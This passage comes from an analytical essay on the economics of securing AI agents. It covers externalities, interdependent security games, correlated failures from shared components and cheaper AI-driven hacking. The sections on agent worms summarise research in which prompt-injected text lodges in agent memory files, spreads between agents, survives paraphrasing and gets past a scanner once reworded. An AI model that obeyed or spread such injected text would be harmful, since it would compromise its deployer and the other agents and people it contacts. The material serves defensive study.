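The first two terms are the productivity gain from AI. It grows with the AI's capability, θ, and with how well prepared the organisation is to use it, μ, but the cost of reorganising work increasingly offsets it as deployment spreads. The third term is the expected loss from breaches. The fraction α/(α + d) is the share of the exposure from AI that the firm leaves undefended. The rest, λαθ, is the damage if a breach occurs, where λ (lambda) is how severe breaches are for this firm. The last term is the cost of defence.

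Choi treats damage as increasing with capability because of an assumption that firms give more capable agents wider access before learning to contain them. A firm that limits each agent's access to what its task requires would weaken or break that link.

In this model, the first unit of defence reduces the firm's expected loss by λθ. If λθ is 1 or less, the first pound spent on defence saves the firm at most a pound and later pounds save less, so the firm does best to spend nothing on defending its AI specifically. Choi stresses that this does not make a breach certain. The firm keeps its ordinary security and leaves only the additional exposure from AI undefended.

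Suppose others lose as much from a breach as the firm does, so that γ, the ratio of their losses to the firm's (Choi's *e*), is 1. The same formulas give the best choice for society if we replace λ with (1 + γ)λ. If λθ is 0.8, the first pound of defence would save the firm only 80p, so the firm doesn't spend it. But it would also save others 80p, for a total of £1.60. The best amount for society is √1.6 − 1, or about 0.26 units of defence for each unit of AI deployed. That would still leave 79% of the additional exposure undefended, because defence quickly becomes less effective as the firm buys more of it.

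Spending nothing on defence is sometimes the right choice. If λθ were below 0.5 in this example, the first pound spent would save less than a pound in total, so a planner who cared about everyone would also leave the AI undefended. The firm's decision differs most sharply from the planner's when λθ is between 0.5 and 1, because the firm buys no defence even though some would be worthwhile. Above 1, the firm buys some, but still too little for each unit it deploys.

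The firm also deploys too much AI. Each additional unit brings a productivity gain that the firm keeps and an expected loss that it shares with others. If θ is 1, λ is 0.8 and μ is 2 (the value Choi uses for illustration), the firm chooses a deployment of 2.2, while the best level for everyone is about 1.47. At 2.2, each unit causes expected losses of 0.8 to the firm and another 0.8 to other people. A regulator who could limit deployment but not make the firm defend it would choose 1.4, slightly below the ideal, because every unit would still be undefended.

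Because firms deploy too much AI, a company that reports record spending on agent security may still be spending too little for what it has deployed. In Choi's illustration for financial services, the firm deploys 1.84 units and spends 1.07 on defence. Under Choi's formulas, the best outcome for everyone is about 0.53 units of deployment and 0.65 of defence. The firm's security budget is larger than the ideal one, but it is spread over more than three times as much AI.

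None of these numbers measures a real industry's effect on outsiders. Choi assumes that external losses are 0.3 times the firm's own losses for retail, 0.5 for industrial firms, 1.0 for financial services and 1.5 for healthcare, and cites no evidence for these ratios. At the healthcare ratio, a regulator who could control only deployment would allow none, but that result depends heavily on the assumed 1.5. The values of λ have a better basis, since Choi scales them from IBM's estimates of what breaches cost in each industry. But Choi sets λ to 1 at the global average cost, $4.88 million, for convenience, so we can't tell from the model which real firms have a λθ below 1.

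Over-deployment also depends on how the rest of the economy responds. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divert computing power to tasks their owners did not authorise, which raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. The incentive problem is similar even without an attacker, because each firm treats the shared risk as something it cannot affect. Firms can install too much AI in an economy with one industry, but Pinter constructs a two-industry case in which one industry installs too little, because expanding its AI would make honest work more rewarding for agents in the other. Choi's model has only one firm, so it cannot capture these effects.

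### Losses that come back to the deployer

The argument for underinvestment weakens if harm to outsiders eventually costs the deployer money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "priced liability wedge" for how much the risk from unchecked agents affects a firm's profits. The smaller the wedge, the more unchecked agents a competitive firm will run. Court-ordered damages can increase the wedge, but so can several pressures that don't require a lawsuit.

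A breach harms the firm itself, which gives it some reason to spend on security. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) compares the share prices of listed companies after cyber incidents with estimates of their prices without the incidents. Data breaches cost companies an average of $1.9 billion in market value, while ransomware attacks had no significant effect. Ransomware mainly disrupts the victim's own business, whereas a data breach also harms the people whose records are exposed. Investors may therefore expect some of the harm to those people to hurt the company too. However, the study covers listed companies, and a small firm that connects an agent to its mailbox has no share price that could fall.

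A firm's losses from a damaged reputation can even exceed the harm it caused. When a customer leaves for a competitor after a breach, the firm loses a sale but the competitor gains one, so the firm loses more than society does. This gives a company like Salesloft, whose chat product was removed from Salesforce's marketplace, a strong incentive to invest in security. But the incentive works only if customers learn whose weakness caused the harm and can switch to another supplier.

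Contracts can improve security even when the public never hears about failures. A large customer can demand audits, limits on access and compensation. The Council of Economic Advisers describes how Target restricted its vendors' access to its network after a breach that began with one of them, and how several large American financial companies set up a joint venture to assess their suppliers. These measures protect the companies that negotiate them. The retailer's suppliers could ask for similar promises about its agent, but people who have no business relationship with the retailer could not.

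Breach-notification laws, which require firms to report certain breaches, help with the attribution problem. According to the council, earlier research found that some disclosure requirements lead firms to improve their security. These laws typically apply when someone obtains personal data, so they do more to address the theft of customer lists than the unauthorized use of computing power.

The 2014 breach at the American retailer Home Depot shows how much of the harm can fall on others. Attackers used a vendor's login to enter its payment systems and obtained the details of about 56 million payment cards. The council reports that the breach cost Home Depot roughly $300 million. A credit union association put the cost to the card issuers at $440 million, based on $8 a card for refunding fraud and replacing the card. Dividing the issuers' cost by Home Depot's gives a γ of about 1.5. This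 estimate is rough, since the association represented some of the injured firms. Home Depot also reached a settlement with the affected credit unions in 2017, so both figures may include part of the same loss. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the time that cardholders spent sorting out the fraud.

Even partial pressure can achieve a lot. Suppose that in the example from Gordon and colleagues, some of the others' $400,000 loss comes back to the firm as compensation. The same formulas then give these results:

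| Share of others' losses that the firm ends up paying | Firm's security spending | Chance of a breach | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 40% | $380,000 |
| Half | $95,959 | 33% | $357,238 |
| All | $126,274 | 28% | $352,548 |

The total cost includes security spending and expected losses. If the firm pays half of the others' losses, it still spends 24% too little, but more than four-fifths of the avoidable cost disappears. This is because the firm buys the most valuable protection first, and the last $30,000 or so prevents only slightly more harm than it costs. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the externality is serious where contracts and reputation work reasonably well.

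### When protection costs more than it saves

Security measures also have costs, which people who recommend them tend to underestimate. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ordinary computer users were behaving rationally when they ignored experts' security advice, because following it took more effort than it was worth.

Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences, phishing took up an average of 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year. Herley valued that checking time at $15.9 billion a year across the United States, compared with about $60 million in direct losses from phishing.

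A security measure does more good than harm only if its cost is less than Δp × H, where H is the harm to a victim and Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming one. Herley complained that experts treated users' effort as free and judged the benefit of their advice by the worst case instead of the average harm.

This differs from the argument that firms ignore other people's losses. Herley notes that banks usually refunded stolen money, which gave users even less reason to be careful. But the phishing calculation does not depend on those refunds. The burden of following the advice is greater than the entire harm from phishing, whoever bears that harm, so a planner who cared equally about everyone would reject the advice too. (Herley also uses "externalities" in a different sense, for indirect burdens such as users' effort.)

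The same test applies to the retailer's agent, again with invented figures. Suppose an employee spends 30 seconds approving each of the agent's 200 daily lookups and messages. That takes about 600 hours a year and costs about £12,000 at £20 an hour. If the approvals cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 1% to 0.5%, they are worthwhile only if a breach would cost everyone affected more than about £2.4 million in total. Limiting the mail tool so it can reply only to the sender's address might cost £500 once. With the same reduction in risk, it would pay for itself within a year if a breach would cost more than £100,000.

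Herley's objection is therefore strongest against measures that take up people's attention every day, and much weaker against a setting that someone changes once. Several of the safeguards missing in the recent incidents were of the second kind, including Vercel's default for stored secrets and the permissions of Cline's agent. Herley wrote about individuals rather than companies. He still supported giving security advice, but called for advice that takes less effort to follow, comes in order of priority and concentrates on the people most at risk.

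Herley also complained that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeeded, and deployers of AI agents now have the same problem. To apply the test, a firm must guess Δp for a technology it has used for a year or two. Past averages may also mislead if most of the harm comes from a few very large breaches that have not happened yet.

### When the externality would be negligible

Several conditions could make the problem too small to matter, and any one of them would be enough.

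Underspending matters little when outsiders lose much less than the deployer. If others lost only a tenth as much as the firm in the example from Gordon and colleagues, the firm would spend $60,000 when the best amount was $67,809. The avoidable cost would be about $380 in a total of $236,000, which is too little to justify a regulator's attention. When others lose as much as the firm does, the avoidable cost is about $27,000. The external loss is ten times larger, but the avoidable cost is about 70 times larger, so small externalities matter less than their size suggests and large ones matter more. The Home Depot figures suggest that large externalities occur, although the figures come from a single breach that involved no AI agent.

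Outsiders could also lose a great deal and recover most of it from the deployer. This seems most plausible for business customers with contracts and lawyers, and least plausible for scattered individuals who each lose a few hours.

Security that a firm buys to protect itself may also protect outsiders. If the retailer uses short-lived tokens to prevent refund fraud, a thief who steals one also has less time to read customers' addresses. If measures like this stopped nearly all attacks on outsiders, further spending would achieve little, even if the potential harm were large. But some measures mainly benefit outsiders. For example, a firm with no secrets on a machine gains little from restricting where that machine can connect.

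Attackers might also easily find another way in if one firm secured its service, as may have been true of the agent that used the open service on Modal. That firm's caution would then prevent less harm to outsiders than was done through its machine, although many firms closing such services could still make attacks harder.

Finally, the remaining measures might fail Herley's test because they cost more than all the harm they would prevent. Requiring constant human approval could plausibly fail it, but adding a login page probably wouldn't.

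These conditions are most likely to hold for attacks such as refund fraud, where the deployer is the main victim, and for customer data that contracts and disclosure laws already cover. They are least likely to hold when an attacker uses a deployer's agent or machine against strangers, because the deployer loses almost nothing, the victims have no contract with it, and the measures that would help them do little for the deployer. The main doubt in such cases is whether the attacker would have used someone else's machine if the deployer's had been secure.

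## Does neglect by some deployers discourage the rest?

In the models of a single firm, everyone else's security is fixed. But companies that give their agents access to one another's systems share some of one another's risks. Suppose the kitchen retailer's support agent exchanges messages with a courier's agent, and each holds a token for the other company's systems. If the courier neglects its agent's security, an attacker can reach the retailer through that agent, however carefully the retailer screens email from strangers. The retailer might then decide that its own precautions aren't worth the money.

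### A game between two firms

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this problem using airlines that must decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Applied to the retailer and the courier, their model has four ingredients:

- c is what it costs a firm to secure its agent.
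- p is the probability that an attacker breaks into an unsecured firm directly.
- q is the probability that an attack reaches a firm through the other one, if the other is unsecured.
- L is the loss from a successful attack, which a firm can suffer only once.

Securing the agent removes the direct risk entirely but does nothing about attacks that arrive through the other firm. The expected costs are:

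| | Courier secures its agent | Courier does not |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer secures its agent | Each: c | Retailer: c + qL; courier: pL |
| Retailer does not | Retailer: pL; courier: c + qL | Each: pL + (1 − p)qL |

If the courier secures its agent, the retailer compares c with pL and invests if c < pL. If the courier does not, the retailer compares c + qL with pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to a stricter condition:

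c < pL(1 − q)

This condition is stricter because, with probability q, the retailer would suffer the loss through the courier anyway, and its own protection would be wasted. A firm that meets it will invest regardless of what the other firm does.

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 0.1, q is 0.2, L is 1,000 and c is 95. If the courier invests, the retailer can spend 95 to avoid an expected loss of 100, so it invests too. If the courier does not invest, spending 95 reduces the retailer's expected loss by only 80, so the retailer doesn't invest either. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its decision alone. Each firm's expected cost is 95 if both invest and 280 if neither does.

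Both outcomes are possible when pL(1 − q) < c < pL, here a cost between 80 and 100. (The working paper reverses this interval at one point.) If c is above 100, neither firm invests. Up to 280, this is the ordinary externality, because both firms would be better off if both invested. Between 80 and 100 the problem is different, because each firm would invest if it could count on the other to do so.

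In this example, the retailer should invest if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the courier will invest too. It may have little basis for estimating that chance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that deployers can see how they set up their own agents but not how others set up the agents they meet.

### What happens with many firms

Kunreuther and Heal extend the game to n identical firms. A dangerous bag can destroy only one plane, so they divide q equally among the other airlines. If nobody else invests, a firm's expected loss from all the others is:

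{1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹} × L

As n grows, this approaches (1 − e^−q)L. With the same p, q and L as before, it falls from 200 with two firms to 183 with ten and to about 181 with very many.

Computer networks are more dangerous, because an attacker who gets into one machine may reach all the others. If q is the chance of spreading to each of them, the expected loss becomes [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹]L, which approaches L as n grows. The table gives the highest cost at which a firm would still invest if none of the others did.

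| Number of firms | An attack can spread to one other firm | An attack can spread to every other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 64 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| Very many | 81.9 | Almost 0 |

If all the others invested, a firm would pay up to 100 for protection in every case. In a network of ten firms, either all or none could therefore end up investing if protection costs between 13.4 and 100.

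Connected agents seem closer to the network than to the airlines, since the thieves who entered Drift's systems could use tokens for hundreds of customers at once. But these results depend heavily on q. If the chance of an attack spreading to each firm were 1% instead of 20%, neglect by all nine others would reduce the value of a firm's own protection by only about 9%. Neglect by others strongly discourages a firm from protecting itself only when it is likely to be breached through them whatever it does. Such a firm could also disconnect from its careless partners or give them less access, an option the game leaves out.

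### Which precautions lose their value

The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 travelled in a transferred bag. According to *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or London because staff assumed that someone had inspected it where it was first checked in. An agent that accepts any request carrying a partner's valid token similarly relies on the partner having checked the request.

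At the time, one airline, El Al, did inspect transferred bags. Heal and Kunreuther put cases like this in a separate class, in which protection works against a threat from any source, as a fully effective vaccine does. Neglect by others then makes protection more valuable. In the two-firm example, complete protection would be worth up to 100 to the retailer if the courier were careful and up to 280 if the courier were careless.

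Deployers can buy both kinds of protection. A filter on email from strangers is like an airline's screening of its own passengers, and it is less useful if attacks can also come through the courier. A cap on refunds applies whether the fraudulent request comes from a stranger or from the courier's hijacked agent. Careless partners therefore give the retailer less reason to filter email from strangers but more reason to limit what its agent can do.

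The all-or-nothing choice in the game is also unrealistic, because a deployer can narrow a few permissions or many. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) lets each firm choose its probability of being immune to an attack, wherever the attack comes from. In this model, a firm chooses more security when an infection is more likely to reach it, so neglect by some firms leads others to spend more. The extra spending can still be wasteful. If a supplier leaves its tokens poorly protected, hundreds of customers may each pay for monitoring that a single fix by the supplier would make unnecessary.

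Finally, discouragement depends on a firm suffering the loss only once. That is roughly true of a leaked customer list, since a second thief who copies the same list may do little extra damage. But in refund fraud, each fake refund costs the retailer more money. If losses add up, stopping direct attacks saves the retailer the full pL however many attacks come through the courier, so the courier's neglect does not affect the retailer's decision.

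### Who could persuade the others

Where firms are stuck in the worse outcome, changing the behaviour of a few may be enough to move the rest. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, screening would cost 85 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for airline 3, which is also the most likely to pass a bomb to the others. While nobody screens, screening is worth only 63 to each of the first two airlines, so neither does it. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen, the value to each of the others rises to at least 90, and both decide to screen as well. Expected costs for airlines 1, 2 and 3 fall from 433, 433 and 352 to 85, 85 and 200.

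Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. A payment of slightly more than 38 would also persuade airline 3 to screen, because screening is worth 162 to it even if the others do nothing, which is 38 less than screening costs. The other two airlines would gain by making that payment themselves. Paying all three enough to screen without relying on one another would take about 82 in total.

The minimum critical coalition is the smallest group of firms whose investment makes all the others want to invest. Under Heal and Kunreuther's assumptions, it consists of the firms that expose others to the largest losses and is also the cheapest group to persuade.

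The agent deployers most likely to encourage others to invest in security by doing so themselves are companies that hold credentials for many other firms. Salesloft could have made hundreds of firms' own precautions more worthwhile by protecting Drift's tokens better. An ordinary retailer exposes too few firms to have that effect. A large platform might also prompt others to invest by refusing connections from poorly secured products. Kunreuther and Heal suggest a similar rule for airlines, in which members of an association would refuse transferred bags from any airline that did not screen them.

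Tipping cannot happen if losses add up, because one firm's investment then doesn't change what protection is worth to another. It also works only on firms that would find protection worth buying once everyone else is secure. For example, better security elsewhere would not have given the Modal customer a reason to add a login.

### When attackers move to another target

One firm's security can also put others in more danger. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a house with a burglar alarm and a sign announcing it, which may send the burglar to a neighbour's house instead.

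As an invented example, suppose an attacker will steal £1,000 from one of ten deployers, chosen at random from those without visible protection. Protection costs each firm £150. At first nobody buys it, because each firm's expected loss is only £100. But if four firms buy it, the expected loss for each of the other six rises to about £167, which is more than the price of protection, so they want it too. Once all ten have bought it, they have spent £1,500 to prevent a loss of £1,000. No firm can safely stop paying, because it would become the only target.

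Acemoglu and colleagues find a similar arms race in networks when the attacker can see how secure each firm is and switch targets easily. If precise targeting is difficult, attacks become nearly random, and firms in symmetric networks again spend too little. The race also disappears if attackers choose victims by size or network position rather than security, since extra protection would not make a firm less likely to be chosen.

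*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* helps identify when this matters by distinguishing scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so needs victims who are visibly worth much more than average. The September 2026 campaign against public code projects looks scalable, as would an email with invisible instructions sent to ten thousand support agents. If the retailer's agent resisted that email, the other 9,999 would be in no more danger, because they would receive it anyway.

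AI may make targeted attacks more common. According to *The Adversarial Discount*, finding weaknesses and moving through a victim's network used to require scarce skill, but attackers can now do more of this with computing power. The paper predicts that attackers will weigh a target's value against their chance of success, so a bank with decent defences may attract more attacks than a small shop with none. It argues that firms will therefore spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing information about threats, although this conclusion does not come from its formal model.

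Attackers also have to see a precaution before it can divert them. They can scan the internet for an endpoint without a login, but they usually can't see a refund cap or a token with narrow permissions until they try to get past it. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Because thieves could not tell which cars had it, it protected other cars too. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was as much as 15 times its cost, and buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Hidden limits on agents are probably more like LoJack than like an alarm with a sign, which makes deployers more likely to underinvest.

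An attacker looking for a machine to use against someone else can often switch easily from one to another. That should not lead owners to try to outspend each other on security, because they have too little at stake.

Evidence on how firms respond is limited. *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (Shim, 2010) predicts that firms will overinvest against targeted attacks and underinvest against untargeted ones. In Korean surveys from 2007 and 2008, however, firms that had experienced targeted attacks invested less in security than firms that had experienced untargeted ones. The prediction could still hold, because it compares each firm's spending with the best level for society, while the surveys compare firms with each other. Weak security may also have attracted the targeted attacks. Still, the surveys show little sign of an arms race in security spending.

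### How firms' efforts combine

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, distinguishes three ways in which individual efforts can combine to determine security, using the defence of a city as an illustration. In the total effort case, the strength of the city wall depends on everyone's combined work. In the weakest link case, the wall fails at its lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

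Neglect discourages other firms most in the weakest-link case. If five firms hold the same customer's address, a thief needs to break into only the least careful one. The firm with the least to gain from security relative to its cost sets the level for all five, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* suggests that the security of interacting agents may work this way. Adding firms is likely to lower the level further, because a larger group is more likely to include one for which security is expensive. But if all the firms had the same costs and benefits, they could settle on the ideal level, since none could rely on another's security to make up for its own neglect.

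Defence against mass attacks is closer to total effort. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, not just against a few easy victims. If enough deployers capped refunds, sending fraudulent emails to every support agent might stop being worthwhile, and even careless deployers would benefit. Some firms can then free-ride. In Varian's model, the firm with the most to gain relative to its cost makes all the effort, but less than would be best for the group.

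Finding a malicious connector is a best-shot problem. One company that finds it and warns the public can protect every other customer, so each may wait for someone else to look. Sharing threat information, which *The Adversarial Discount* discusses, has a similar free-rider problem but needs more than one contributor, because no single firm can see a whole campaign from its own systems.

Varian also shows that the three cases call for different legal rules. When security depends on total effort, a court can achieve the right level by making the firm that could prevent a failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. When security depends on the weakest link, that rule generally fails because several firms must all be careful. The court instead has to set a standard of care and hold liable only the firms that fall below it.

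## When do separate failures add up to a systemic risk?

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide so that the total harm far exceeds that of isolated breaches. If a thousand retailers each lose a customer list in a different month, investigators, banks and customers can deal with the breaches one at a time, but they may be unable to keep up if all the breaches happen in the same week. Failures of AI agents could spread or coincide because many deployers rely on one flawed model, connector or framework, because hijacked agents infect other agents, or because automation lets attackers break into many small deployers separately.

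### One flaw in many places

Suppose that 1,000 deployers each face a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the average is 10 a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same connector, and that the only risk is a 1% chance each year that attackers find a flaw in it. The average is still 10 breaches a year, but each year has either none or 1,000.

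| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer's chance of a breach | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of breaches in a year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of a year with no breaches | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 breaches | About 0.15% | 1%, and then all 1,000 fail |

Real cases lie somewhere in between. Let n be the number of deployers, p the chance that each suffers a breach, and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two deployers' breaches, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always happen together. The standard deviation of the yearly total is then:

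√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Someone comparing two firms would almost certainly not notice a correlation of 0.01 between their failures. Across 1,000 deployers, that correlation raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from about 3 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32.

A deployer assessing its own risk would estimate a 1% annual chance of a breach in each of these cases, multiply it by its own loss, and set the same security budget. No single firm's risk register would show the correlation between firms. Pooling everyone's records might not reveal it either, and would usually make the more dangerous case, a shared flaw, look safer. Ten years of records from all 1,000 deployers would contain about 100 breaches if their flaws were independent, but would have a 90% chance of containing none if they shared one flaw.

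Correlation does not change the average number of breaches, so it matters only if breaches do more damage together than apart. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a breach costs outsiders £50,000 when it happens alone and £100,000 when every victim needs the same investigators and replacement suppliers at once. Outsiders' expected losses are then £500,000 a year with independent flaws and £1 million with a shared one. A deployer that switched to a different connector would pay the whole cost of switching and remove only about a thousandth of that risk. (Bunched losses are also hard to insure.)

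Agents already share many components. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, the agent program that the altered Cline release installed, had over 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Criminals also target shared code. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes Google's findings about TeamPCP, a group that compromised software on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, three services from which developers download components. The group's malware steals credentials, and later versions also tamper with the workspaces of AI coding assistants.

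Free-riding can leave shared components poorly protected. The Heartbleed flaw exposed web traffic around the world because so many sites used OpenSSL, a free encryption program. Technology firms then funded OpenSSL's maintenance through a joint initiative, but sarahbmyers argues in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* that such funding arrived during crises and never lasted. sarahbmyers expects the same weakness in agents, because large firms secure only what helps them sell products.

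Sharing a component can still be the better choice. If a well-funded maker's connector cut each deployer's risk from 1% to 0.2%, outsiders' expected losses in the example would fall to £200,000 a year, even though all the breaches would happen at once. The shared connector would be worse than independent flaws only if each simultaneous breach cost outsiders more than £250,000, five times the cost of a lone breach. Attackers may also fail to reach every deployer before someone repairs the flaw, as when Cline withdrew its altered release within hours.

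### From one agent to the next

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to another. A worm for AI agents could be ordinary text, a prompt injection that gets an agent to do something harmful and then send the same text to other agents. Whether it spreads depends on a rule from the study of epidemics:

new infections per infected agent = contacts × chance that a contact complies

An infected agent can reach other agents before somebody cleans it up. If it infects more than one of them on average, the outbreak tends to grow, and if it infects fewer than one, the outbreak dies out.

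Suppose, as an illustration, that an infected agent reaches 20 others and each has an 8% chance of complying with its instructions. Each infected agent then infects 1.6 others on average, and the tenth round produces about 110 new infections. If deployers fully protect a share f of all agents, the average falls to 1.6 × (1 − f), which is below 1 once f exceeds 37.5%. With half of all agents protected, the average would be 0.8, and an outbreak that began with one agent would infect five on average, including the first. Owners of unprotected agents could therefore benefit from protection that others paid for.

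Reducing contacts works as well as reducing compliance. The kitchen retailer never considered capping messages to new addresses. A cap that halved the number of agents each infected agent could reach would bring the figure down to 0.8.

Researchers have made text spread this way in laboratories. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the makers worked on repairs. A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools, files and messages. Agents on these frameworks reread certain files on a schedule, such as lists of pending tasks. In the attack, an agent reads a hostile message in a shared channel and copies the text into one of these files. At its next scheduled check, the agent reads the file, follows the instructions in the text and posts the text where other agents will see it.

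After the first message, the attack needed no further human action. The text made three hops between agents on different frameworks, and the researchers did not have to adapt it to each framework. They also used AI to find wording that would survive when agents summarised or paraphrased it. By analysing the source code, they found 31 files or memory stores across the three frameworks that could carry such text.

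Zha and Wang published only aggregate results, describing compliance as "high" for some kinds of file and "lower" for others. That is not enough to work out whether an outbreak would grow. They also designed a defence that keeps an agent from rereading outside text as trusted instructions and restricts its riskiest actions after it has read such text. In their tests, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt ordinary work.

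In an earlier experiment, from March 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured infection rates in unmodified copies of OpenClaw running on five language models. They delivered the hostile text by web link, by direct message or through an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and each delivery carried one of three harmful tasks. They ran every combination of model, delivery route and task 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. They counted an attack as successful only if the text entered the agent's configuration file, the task ran after a restart, and the agent later passed the text on during an ordinary conversation.

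The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, with rates ranging from 40% for the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, and success rates on the first attempt alone ranged from 22% to 62%. In 90 further runs, the researchers let the infection travel up to five hops. Infections that used add-ons averaged 4.8 hops, while those that used direct messages averaged 3.0 because each agent reworded the instructions and weakened them.

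### Safe for the deployer, dangerous for everyone else

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw's own security settings with four of the models. One setting restricts the commands an agent can run. Another confines its tools to a sandbox, a closed-off container whose changes disappear when the session ends.

| Setting | Agent stores the text | Harmful task runs | Agent passes the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
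| Neither | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions protected the deployer from all three harmful tasks but left its contacts in nearly as much danger as before. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. A deployer using a local threat model could test this setting, see that the attack no longer harms it, and reasonably stop there. This result supports the argument in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that securing agents one at a time cannot address threats that arise from their interaction.

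The sandbox stopped the infection completely, but deployers have to turn it on. The researchers found 50 configurations on GitHub that people had apparently used in practice, and none enabled either setting. People who publish their configuration files may be less careful than others, so the true share of deployers who enable a setting is probably above zero, but it would have to be far above zero to stop a worm like this one.

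To estimate how far the infection could spread, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent meets five others per round of interaction. That gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent in the first round, depending on the model. Agents never removed the text in the tests, so an infected agent would keep infecting others until a person intervened. In a projection with 40,000 agents, 95% to 97% end up infected if people clean up 5% of the infected agents each round, and 37% to 58% if they clean up half. By the same formulas, deployers would have to protect about 97% to 99% of all agents to prevent an outbreak at the 5% cleanup rate, and 50% to 76% at the 50% rate.

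These projections are much weaker evidence than the trials. The researchers assumed the number of contacts rather than measuring it, and treated every agent as equally well connected. The test channels had no human onlookers and none of the other traffic that might distract an agent from the hostile text. The researchers accept that a real worm would spread more slowly. A worm can also spread only to contacts that are agents. The kitchen retailer's agent writes mostly to people, so it might infect almost no other agents today, however easily it could be infected itself. That would change if the retailer's customers and suppliers began to use agents to read their mail.

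Variety among products might slow a worm without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues adapted their worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework with a scanner that checks add-ons for dangerous commands. The scanner blocked the original version every time, but reworded versions got through. With the least resistant model, the adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the add-on attack on OpenClaw. Changing the model might not help either, since the malicious add-on succeeded against four of the five models in 87% to 91% of trials. Deployers who choose different products may therefore still have correlated risks.

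### When small firms become worth attacking

Attackers can also do widespread harm without a shared flaw or a worm, by breaking into many small deployers one after another. This used to be impractical for attacks that needed skill. If a break-in took $100,000 of an expert's time, nobody would spend that to get $5,000 worth of data, so a small deployer could assume it was too small to attract skilled intruders.

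That assumption has become much less safe in 2026. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) describes a study by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, in which AI agents completed sophisticated hacking challenges for under $50 in model costs. People would typically have charged close to $100,000 for the same work. An attack pays if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. At a 10% chance of success, those prices would lower the smallest worthwhile gain from about $1 million to about $500.

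Real companies' systems are messier than set challenges, but investigators have found similarly low costs in attacks on them. According to Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), one criminal directed AI agents at more than 1,200 websites and got into sites belonging to over 100 companies. Successful intrusions cost roughly $50 each. Even if every failed attempt had cost as much, the total would have been only about $600 per company breached. The named victims included large manufacturers such as Deere and Cummins, so the campaign is better evidence that attacks have become cheap than that attackers are shifting towards small firms.

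Other campaigns had a similar scale. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator who automated more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. The Google findings reported by The Hacker News include a criminal group whose agents stole thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. A deployer that reviews its logs once a week would learn of such a theft long after it ended.

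Some attackers have gained far less from AI. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* quotes an investigator's estimate that a coding agent made one group 30% to 50% faster. Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions. That speedup cuts the labour in each attack by a quarter to a third, whereas the Wiz and Irregular figures imply that the cost fell to a two-thousandth of its former level. Criminals must also still turn stolen data into money, which may now be the more expensive part of attacking a small firm.

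Cheaper attacks raise small deployers' own risk, which gives them more reason to protect themselves. But a firm that estimates this risk from past experience will react late, and it will still bear little of the cost when attackers use its systems to attack others.

If cheap attacks raised each deployer's yearly risk in the earlier example from 1% to 5%, the 1,000 deployers would suffer about 50 breaches a year instead of 10, with a standard deviation of about 7. The breaches would be costly, but their number would be fairly predictable from year to year. They would become a systemic problem if they came faster than anyone could respond, or if the credentials stolen in each one let attackers carry out several more.

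### What NotPetya cost other firms

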